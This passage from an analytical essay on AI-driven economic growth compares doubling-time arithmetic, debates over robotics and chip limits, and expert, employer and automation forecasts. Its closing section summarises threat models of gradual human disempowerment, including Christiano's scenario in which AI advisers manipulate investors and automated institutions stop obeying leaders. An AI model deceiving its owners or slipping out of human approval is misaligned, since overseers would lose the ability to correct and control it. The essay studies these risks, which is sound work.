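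| Doubling time of the machine-run sector | From 0.1% to half of output | From 0.1% to 90% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 14 years |
| 2 years | 21 years | 28 years |
| 3 years | 33 years | 43 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting share. Starting at 0.01% instead of 0.1% adds only 3.4 years when the sector doubles annually. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to two adds eleven years. Binder's figures for the doubling time run from under a year to three years, depending mainly on consumption and working hours, so they are compatible with anything from a decade to a generation.

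All of these paths are logistic curves, like those for tractors and electric motors. With a one-year doubling time, going from 10% to 90% takes 6.5 years, a fifth of the time tractors took. With a three-year doubling time, it takes 21 years, which is faster than tractors but, unlike the 6.5-year path, within historical experience.

The calculation can't give a date because it starts from a sector that does not exist yet. By Cotra's removal test, the share of production that needs no people is still zero, not 0.1%. The result is a share of physical output, not of spending or decisions, so a machine-run factory counts in full even if its human owners decide what it makes.

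### Chips, demand and other limits

Chips may be the hardest product to scale up. Cotra notes that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their most advanced chips, and that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. Binder replies that the chips needed to automate production would be a small fraction of total output, so an economy could compensate for slow construction by making its chip industry larger than necessary.

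This reply deals with cost better than with know-how. An input-output table averages many products within each industry, so it can't show a specialised machine that only one supplier knows how to build. Binder acknowledges that a broader category could hide such a bottleneck. If one exists, spending ten times as much on chip factories might only lengthen the queue for that machine.

Another objection is that nobody would want so much output. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that people remain the final consumers of what an economy produces. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would grow faster than consumption, profits would collapse, and investors would be left with the equivalent of China's empty new cities. Hammond was responding to earlier economic models of explosive growth,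 but his argument applies equally to Binder's.

Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings, so at full speed it would take less than four years after the transition. Growth beyond that would require new wants or rivalry. Two countries that fear each other have no natural point to stop building factories and weapons, and Binder expects competition to keep investment high. A lack of demand seems unlikely to prevent the first tenfold increase, but it might well end growth after that in a peaceful world.

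Hammond also objects that models of explosive growth depend on the assumption that doubling the capital exactly doubles the output. If output rises by even slightly less, returns diminish and growth eventually slows. He adds that new ideas are getting harder to find, citing an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years.

Binder's calculation assumes no research at all, so the point about ideas doesn't affect it. Diminishing returns would slow the growth it predicts, by an amount that depends on how quickly they diminish. If output grows in proportion to capital raised to the power 0.95, output per unit of capital falls by 11% when capital has grown tenfold and by 29% when it has grown a thousandfold. Growth would slow, but only after the economy had become unrecognisable. If the power is 0.8, the falls are 37% and 75%, and growth slows within a few doublings of capital.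 Hammond is right about the long run in both cases, but only in the second would growth slow soon enough to prevent a very fast decade.

Returns diminish when something, such as land, is in fixed supply, but what is scarce can change. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a study of the Industrial Revolution, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750. In the old economy, which relied on land for food, fuel and animal power, this growth should have raised land rents sharply. Rents stayed almost flat, probably because coal replaced wood and other products of the land. An automated economy might escape a shortage of copper in a similar way by using aluminium wires. But the British economy had decades to make the change, so the precedent is weaker evidence that substitution can happen quickly.

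Some tasks might still need people. If people must do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. The bottleneck formula gives this result when no task can replace another. It assumes that the freed workers are willing to move, live in the right places and can learn the work. If only half of them move, the limit is a little over tenfold. An economy that doubled every year would reach 20-fold growth in just over four years, so engineers would have that long, plus the transition, to automate the remaining tasks. Binder thinks they would probably succeed. The tasks that matter are those industry needs, such as wiring new factories, rather than medicine or childcare.

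Governments might also restrict automation. Binder explains in Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* why competition makes such restraint unstable. A country that refused robots would fall behind one that accepted them, and in an economy that doubles annually, a two-year head start means four times the output. This argument shows why a permanent worldwide ban would be difficult. It applies less to delay, because a few large countries hold much of the chip industry and could slow the build-out for years without agreeing to stop it forever.

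Binder considers a delay of a few years in adopting AI negligible when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects firms to take on AI workers much as they would skilled employees. But tractors and electric motors took about 30 years to spread, and a delay that long would matter. His argument is stronger for new factories, which have no old equipment or habits to replace.

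### Robots today

The machines that would start this process are still scarce. The 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024 mostly did preprogrammed tasks. Cotra believes that manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she agrees that these are not very useful yet. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-size one, but these low prices don't mean that the robots can do a worker's job.

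Binder estimates that an automated robot industry could double in about a year, and notes that Davidson and Hadshar, Epoch AI, and Trammell and Korinek reach similar results. All of these estimates assume full automation, so their agreement is not evidence that full automation will happen. In 2025, Epoch AI thought it plausible that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030, but only under aggressive assumptions about a surge in demand.

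Even if production doubles every year, building a large stock of robots from a small base takes many years. If manufacturers make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double production every year, they will have built 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. To build 100 million within ten years, they would have to multiply production by about 2.6 every year.

### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

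Self-sufficient AI means AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and expand themselves without human work. This is a stricter condition than fast industrial growth, because an economy that needed people for one task in 20 could grow enormously but would stop without them.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%, gives a median estimate of fifty years, and sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

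Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about whether robots are held back by their hardware or by the AI that controls it. Lee calls the human hand miraculous because it has so many touch sensors and moves so precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard. Cotra suspects the AI is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot hardware useful quite suddenly.

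Remote control offers some evidence for her view. As Binder points out, people have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. People with simple split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. A capable mind can therefore do skilled work with clumsy hands. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

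Lee's case is stronger on reliability. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days. Binder's $30,000 robot has to work nonstop for six weeks to earn back its price. If it wears out after one week, its labour costs about $179 an hour. If it lasts a year, the cost is $3.40 an hour before electricity and repairs. Teleoperated arms don't answer Lee's point about reliability, because the hospitals and nuclear plants that use them can afford expensive machines and the people to maintain them.

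Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. He visited its operation at George Mason University in Virginia six years before the debate and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects maintenance costs and thin profits. He drew a similar lesson from driverless taxis, whose record is described earlier.

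A delivery robot saves only the cost of carrying a sandwich, so it may be a poor guide to the automation of more valuable work. Demand for chips far exceeds supply, and Cotra expects strong pressure to automate the factories that make them. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make a chip factory run much faster. He thinks the expertise of the people who fix the machines may be what is scarce.

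Most of that expertise has never been written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which setting prevents a fault in one machine.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer assumes that companies automate factories while the experts are still there to teach, so it works for chip making but less well for the thousands of minor suppliers whose work nobody has much reason to automate. Her argument for those suppliers relies on general-purpose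 robots that can learn many tasks, much as language models learned essay writing and coding together.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need shortly before it needed none. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could need only a few thousand people, to do odd jobs. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, because he expects people to keep the last 1% or so of many jobs, and 1% of the work of a billion people would still take ten million people.

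The number of human workers that AI systems need matters for safety long before it reaches zero. AI systems that needed tens of millions of workers would depend on the cooperation of something like a country. Cotra points out that if they needed only a thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

Once robots work as well as people and are cheap to run, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion of them. That is close to the 13 to 17 years it would take if the number of robots doubled every year, so Lee is not especially pessimistic about manufacturing. Most of the fifty years in his forecast pass before mass production begins, while engineers make robots dexterous and durable enough.

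Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on humanoid robots alone. She can imagine AI systems far more intelligent than people directing laboratory research that produces tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that both matches a bird's energy efficiency and lands on a branch.

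Cotra and Lee both say that the next two or three years of robotics could change their minds. Cotra wants to see graphs of how good robotic hands are and how many humanoids factories produce. Lee would watch how many of the robots there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If machines spread but humanoids stay rare, Lee would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role beside specialised equipment, while Cotra would still look at whether machines of any kind had taken over more of the work at TSMC and in power stations.

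## What experts forecast, and how earlier forecasts fared

Cotra's and Lee's dates are individual judgements. Researchers have also surveyed economists, AI specialists and employers, and some of the earlier forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups how AI would affect the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the survey, which ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and most of the experts earned $100 an hour for it.

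Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each would fit best.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can | 47.4% |
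| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

On average, economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress. AI experts gave 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%. AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

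The economists then forecast the economy based on how they expected AI to develop, and again assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress. The table compares the forecasts based on their own expectations with those for the rapid scenario.

| Median economist's forecast | Recent figure | 2050, own view of AI | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
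| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

According to the paper's abstract, the experts overall forecast growth of around 4% a year under rapid progress. AI experts alone forecast 5.3% and superforecasters 4.0%. No group's median forecast came near the 30% that some researchers consider possible.

Economists expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% under rapid AI progress, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI. Under slow progress, the economists expected participation to fall to 59.2%, mostly because the population is ageing. The difference between the two scenarios is about 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of the 270 million American adults, which the researchers round down to 10 million. This method assumes that AI displaces nobody in the slow scenario,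 so it probably understates AI's effect a little.

Economists forecast that even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, 55% of adults would still be in the labour force twenty years later. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies spread slowly, as electrification, cars and personal computers did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, also lists trade wars, ageing populations, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

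The diffusion argument is at least consistent, since two economists can agree about AI in 2030 and still expect machines to do very different shares of work in 2050. Suppose machines do 5% of some kind of work in 2030. If their share then grows as tractors' did, with a diffusion time of about 30 years, they will do half of that work by 2050. If the diffusion time is 12 years, as in the regions where hybrid corn spread more slowly, they will do 99%.

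The economists were also unsure of their forecasts. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 80% range for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. The researchers pooled all the economists' forecasts and found about a 14% chance that labor force participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

The economists expected rapid AI progress to reduce manual jobs more than office jobs. In their rapid scenario, skilled trades and industrial jobs fall from about 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while business and analytical jobs stay at about 20%. Superforecasters expected these office jobs to fall to 16%. Today's evidence fits the superforecasters' view better, because AI agents already do some office tasks and useful general-purpose robots hardly exist.

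The Institute's summary calls these 69 people "leading economists", but only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers invited. About 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey. Those who did were younger and had published less in top journals than those who did not. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which the researchers acknowledge may have pulled the forecasts towards past trends.

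### Disagreement about arrival and about effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread among economists | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
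|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome of a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome of a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement. Economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive.

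A rough calculation shows why the last two rows are so small. If a scenario has probability *p* and changes growth by *d* percentage points, uncertainty about whether it happens adds a variance of

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*²

With *p* = 0.14 and *d* = 1, roughly what these economists believe, this comes to 0.12. The total variance of their growth forecasts for 2030 is 2.23, so uncertainty about whether rapid progress will arrive accounts for about 5% of it. If they thought rapid progress would add 20 points to growth, that uncertainty would contribute a variance of 48, far more than all other sources combined.

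The result therefore depends on the sample's view that even very capable AI changes growth by about a percentage point. It describes disagreement among economists who mostly share that view, not debates between them and people who expect 30% growth. Cunningham may be right that many of those debates arise because the two sides mean different things by capable AI. Karger and colleagues concede that two people may have imagined different levels of AI ability within the same scenario. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, so it counts some disagreement about capabilities as disagreement about effects. This can't matter much for growth, because the medians for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart.

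Forecasts from the Institute's regular panel support their reading. In February 2026, its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than the study's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals when machines will outperform people. About half the respondents get a question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when machines can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others get a question about "full automation of labour", defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year in which the pooled probability reaches 50%.

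| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The latest come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate most of the AI agents now in use. The group invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

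The 56-year gap between the two latest dates makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, offers one explanation, that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as capability. That contradicts AI Impacts' own definition, which requires only that someone could build the machines. The survey also told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. But they may have thought about adoption anyway, since "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and customers, and "task" does not.

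The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then named one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first probably leads people to choose a later date. The people asked about "every task" got no such prompt and may have imagined typical tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

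Statistical analysis makes survey forecasts look somewhat more precise than they are. Each respondent gives three points, such as the chance of success by three different years. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A date like 2098 is well beyond the years some respondents were asked about, so it depends partly on the shape of the curve.

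According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Until someone explains it, neither date deserves much trust on its own. The change over time is more informative because the wording has stayed largely the same. The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives later dates for a narrower achievement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system must beat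 a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system could meet that standard without being able to fit a pipe, which AI Impacts' "every task" includes.

### Employers' forecasts of automation

Since 2018, the World Economic Forum has asked large employers how they divide work between people and machines and how they expect that division to change.

| Survey | Machines' share at the time | Forecast | What later surveys found |
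|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, 52% by 2025 | 34% in 2023 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 | 34% in 2023 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | 22% mainly machines, 30% people and machines together | About a third each by 2030 | Not yet due |

Employers surveyed in 2018 expected machines' share of work to rise by 13 percentage points in four years. The 2023 survey found that it had risen by five points in five years, less than a third of the forecast pace. The 2020 forecast was less accurate still. Employers expected a rise of 14 points in five years, but the share rose by one point in the first three. In 2023, respondents expected the share to reach 42% in 2027, five years later than originally forecast.

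In 2025 the Forum changed its categories. Employers now separate tasks done mainly by people (47%), mainly by technology (22%) and by both together (30%). These categories describe modern work better, but they make it impossible to tell whether the forecasts for 2025 came true. The machines' share is 52%, matching the 2018 forecast, if all the combined tasks count as machine work, 37% if half of them do, and 22% if none do.

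The surveys are also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Different companies answered each time (about 300 in 2018 and more than 1,000 in 2025), and the Forum switched from asking about hours of work to asking about tasks. Few firms record what share of their tasks machines do, so the executives were estimating the present as well as the future. A change of a point or two between surveys may mean nothing, but automation fell short of the forecasts by much more than that both times. This may be because employers reported their automation plans, which tend to run late.

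### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, estimates which occupations computers could technically take over, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne state that they did not estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Journalists often misreported the figure as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear.

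Their method had three steps:

1. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, marking each as fully automatable or not.
2. They took nine O\*NET ratings of abilities that computers then lacked, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others.
3. A statistical model learned how the ratings related to the 70 judgements and gave a probability for each of 702 occupations. Those above 70% counted as high risk.

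The 47% figure therefore rests on experts' 2013 opinions about 70 occupations, which a model extended to other occupations. Counting jobs alone can't show whether it was right. American payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025, which refutes the journalists' version of the claim but not the paper's.

The estimates for individual occupations are more informative. The model gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of automation. That looks reasonable as a statement about technology, since driverless taxis now work in several cities, though they do only a tiny share of all driving. Accountants and auditors got 94%, but the United States employed more of them in 2023 than in 2013. Software has taken over much bookkeeping, but accountants and auditors also advise clients and sign accounts.

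In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated for the OECD that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They used what individual workers reported doing, so two people with the same job title could face different risks. Most workers in the "high risk" occupations did at least some work that was hard to automate. The difference between 47% and 9% therefore comes mostly from assessing individual jobs instead of whole occupations. Neither figure measures how fast firms automate.

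Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up less well than their headline estimate. They assumed creative work was hard to automate, so they gave writers a 4% probability of automation, graphic designers 8% and developers of software applications 4%. Language and image models have since made some of their fastest progress in these fields. Karger and colleagues still describe the paper as the standard baseline for classifying occupations by exposure to computers, but it predates generative AI and is a poor guide to which office jobs AI will change first.

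### When forecasters expected too little

Forecasts of AI's abilities on tests, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2016, AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, but it could do so by 2023.

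A single surprise is weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, as is the fact that AI Impacts' respondents moved their date for every task closer in each later survey. A group of well-calibrated forecasters should revise its dates later about as often as earlier. But people remember striking failures, so the known surprises may not be representative. Some forecasts were also too optimistic, including those of companies that promised driverless cars by 2020 and overestimated capability as well as adoption.

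In these cases, forecasters mostly underestimated AI on digital tasks with clear marking schemes, while firms overestimated how soon machines would do physical work or take over a larger share of the business. The forecasters' underestimates are a reason to suspect that the 14% chance economists gave rapid progress is too low for cognitive work. They are weaker evidence about robots, which the rapid scenario also includes. The record can't test the economists' forecast of 3.5% growth in that scenario, because nothing like it has happened before.

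### Dorr's forecast for 2045

Adam Dorr makes the boldest of these forecasts in his 2025 essay *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics*. He works at RethinkX, a think tank that studies how new technologies displace old ones. He writes that by 2045 machines will be able to do virtually everything a person can do, better and for a tiny fraction of the cost.

He argues mainly from history, claiming that disruptions take 15 to 20 years and that cars had replaced horses in most regions within 15 years of their introduction. His other examples include electric light and digital cameras. He expects humanoid robots to follow the same curve, with demand for tens to hundreds of millions of them a year.

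Horses are a weaker example than Dorr suggests. Cars quickly replaced them for passenger travel in many cities, but animals still supplied 60% of the pulling power on American farms in 1930, more than twenty years after Ford introduced the Model T. A period of 15 to 20 years is towards the faster end of the historical range for diffusion. Dorr also picks technologies that succeeded. Nuclear power, which its supporters once expected to dominate, reached about 17% of the world's electricity in the 1990s and then lost share.

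The larger problem is deciding when the 15 to 20 years begin. A car could already do a carriage horse's job when people started buying it, and a digital camera could already take photographs. No robot on sale today can do most of what a plumber or a nurse does. Human labour also consists of thousands of different jobs, and machines may become competitive in each at a different time. If each replacement takes 15 to 20 years, machines would have to become competitive in the hardest jobs between 2025 and 2030 for every replacement to finish by 2045. Past substitutions can't show that this will happen, because they show only how fast a product spreads once it works.

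Dorr supports his case by calculating that a robot that costs $10,000 over its lifetime and works 22 hours a day for five years would cost about 25 cents an hour. Current humanoids don't last that long, but even Binder's $30,000 robot would cost less than $4 an hour if it lasted a year. That is far below American wages, though not below wages everywhere. If robots become capable and even moderately durable, their cost is unlikely to prevent them from replacing many workers in rich countries.

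Dorr also argues that people will not remain the robots' partners. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and by 2015, he writes, a chess program could beat the strongest human-computer teams every time. "Every time" must be an exaggeration, since, as Cotra points out, a person can still draw by deferring to the program. But the human contribution did disappear, about 18 years after Deep Blue's win. Chess has fixed rules and an indisputable result for every game, so a program could practise against itself millions of times, but a robot can't learn to rewire old houses by practising on millions of them.

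His history therefore supports a more limited forecast. Once cheap, capable robots exist for a job, they could take over most of it in a couple of decades, perhaps sooner. Whether that process ends in 2045 depends on robotics research, and Cotra and Lee's disagreement better reflects what people know about that.

### The closest question to AI direction

In these surveys, researchers asked what AI will be able to do, what will happen to growth and jobs, or how much of the work machines will perform. None asked what share of economic activity AI will direct. Even if Dorr's forecast came true in full, people might still decide what the machines made.

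The closest question, from Karger and colleagues' survey, was about the percentage of working hours in which people use generative AI. The median economist expected it to rise from 3.4% in 2024 to 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050. Under rapid progress, the forecast for 2050 was 62%. AI experts forecast 60% and superforecasters 33%, one of the widest gaps between groups in the study.

This measure shows how much of people's work involves AI, which puts a rough upper limit on how many of them could be taking instructions from it. It can't distinguish a clerk who uses AI to tidy an email from one who spends the morning on a list of tasks that AI drew up. It also excludes older software, so a ride-hailing driver who follows an app's instructions all day may count as zero.

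Full delegation could even lower the figure. Suppose six of an office's ten workers use AI for all their work, so AI assists 60% of the hours worked. If the firm replaces those six with AI agents and the other four still work without AI, the figure drops to zero even though AI does most of the office's work.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the rapid scenario, AI performs at the level of a highly competent chief executive, so it would be able to direct a company's work. The researchers did not ask how many companies would put an AI in charge. They could ask forecasters what share of paid hours people will spend in 2035 on tasks that software assigned without anyone's approval. Surveys of workers could then measure that share, much as the EU's workplace safety agency already asks whether technology sets the pace of people's work.

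## Whether people would keep the decisions

Share traders, lenders and metro operators let machines make millions of individual decisions but kept setting the goals themselves. Companies could do the same with more capable AI. Several AI researchers doubt this would last, because human approval takes time, and a company that insists on it may lose business to one that doesn't.

### The argument from competition

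The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems become able to make most business decisions at least as well as people, and much faster and more cheaply.
2. Waiting for a person's approval then costs a company more than the mistakes that person would catch.
3. Companies that bear this cost lose customers and investors to companies that don't.
4. Owners, customers and governments do not make every company keep human approval.

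The conclusion is that human approval becomes a formality, or disappears, in the companies that survive. This could happen even if no manager wants it and no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect strict human oversight to become a serious competitive disadvantage, partly for reasons other than speed. A company can copy an AI system by adding computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, and few similar costs apply to AI. Workers and companies also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would leave fewer people able to take the decisions back.

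Whether approval is worth its cost depends on the decision. A company gains from a review if

chance of catching a costly mistake × loss avoided > cost of the review + cost of the delay

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a person spends half an hour reviewing each small purchase, at $100 an hour, and prevents a $5,000 mistake once in 200 purchases. Each review costs $50 and saves $25 on average, so the company drops it. Reviewing the plan for a $50 million factory might cost $100,000 and prevent the loss of the whole sum once in 100 cases. That saves $500,000 on average, so the company keeps it. If better AI made such errors ten times rarer, the average saving would fall to $50,000, and the company would drop this review too. On this reasoning, people would lose small, frequent decisions first, and large ones only once they could rarely improve on the AI's plan.

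The formula treats every bad decision as a mistake. But some choices, such as whether to expand or pay larger dividends, depend on what the owners want, and greater accuracy can't settle them.

The premise that slower companies lose is also only partly true. Less efficient companies can stay in business, as the wide productivity gaps between American factories show. A company might therefore survive for decades if human approval added 3% to its costs, but it would be less likely to survive if approval made it ten times slower than its rivals.

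### How control could slip away

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, turned the argument into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can direct staff without their help. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials and construction, increasingly trade with one another. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Courts find no harm to act on, because the companies sell people plenty of cheap goods. Countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

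Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to avoid losing the companies' business. All the versions end the same way because competition drives events, whichever company takes each step. Reforming one company would therefore achieve little, though Critch thinks the overall problem can be solved.

If AI managers did what shareholders wanted, shareholders could spend the profits on themselves, so it is not obvious why companies owned by people would end up producing for production's sake. One possible reason is that the companies that spend least on people grow fastest. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays 3 points to its owners to spend and grows by 7%. After 50 years, the first group is four times as large as the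 second. If the growth rates were 100% and 70%, as might be possible in a fully automated economy, the first group would be four times as large in less than nine years. The owners who spend would still be getting richer, so they would be worse off only if the larger group outbid them for something scarce, such as land or energy.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a different route in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error makes AI good at reaching goals that people can measure, such as higher reported profits, but helps much less with goals that are hard to measure, such as giving an investor real influence over a company. In his account, investors still "own" shares in profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they are having an effect. Leaders may one day find that automated institutions no longer follow their orders.

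Christiano was describing what failure would look like. In the comments below the post, he wrote that his median outcome was that people make AI follow their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued there that a half-controlled world would not last, because people would either use fairly trustworthy AI to build more trustworthy AI and reverse most of the damage, or lose the power to do so and end up losing almost everything. Shulman's hopeful case depends on people noticing the problem in time, but Christiano expects serious disagreement about whether anything is wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

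Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to governments. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and people can steer production through what they buy mainly because they earn wages. If wages disappeared, governments could tax AI companies and give people an income. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or labour. The paper compares such a state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments are often less accountable to their citizens.

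Norway is a counterexample, since it became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that countries would do better to decide how to share AI's proceeds before wages fall.

Kulveit and colleagues write that people could be disempowered in a relative or an absolute sense. In the relative case, people stay rich but influence a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The competition argument alone supports only the relative case. The absolute case also requires governments to fail to protect people's incomes and access to resources.

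*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because people losing jobs and income can vote or strike while governments and employers still need them.

### How large the incentive might be

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and companies can create more agents by buying more computing power. Across 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and its economy ended up more than three times as large.

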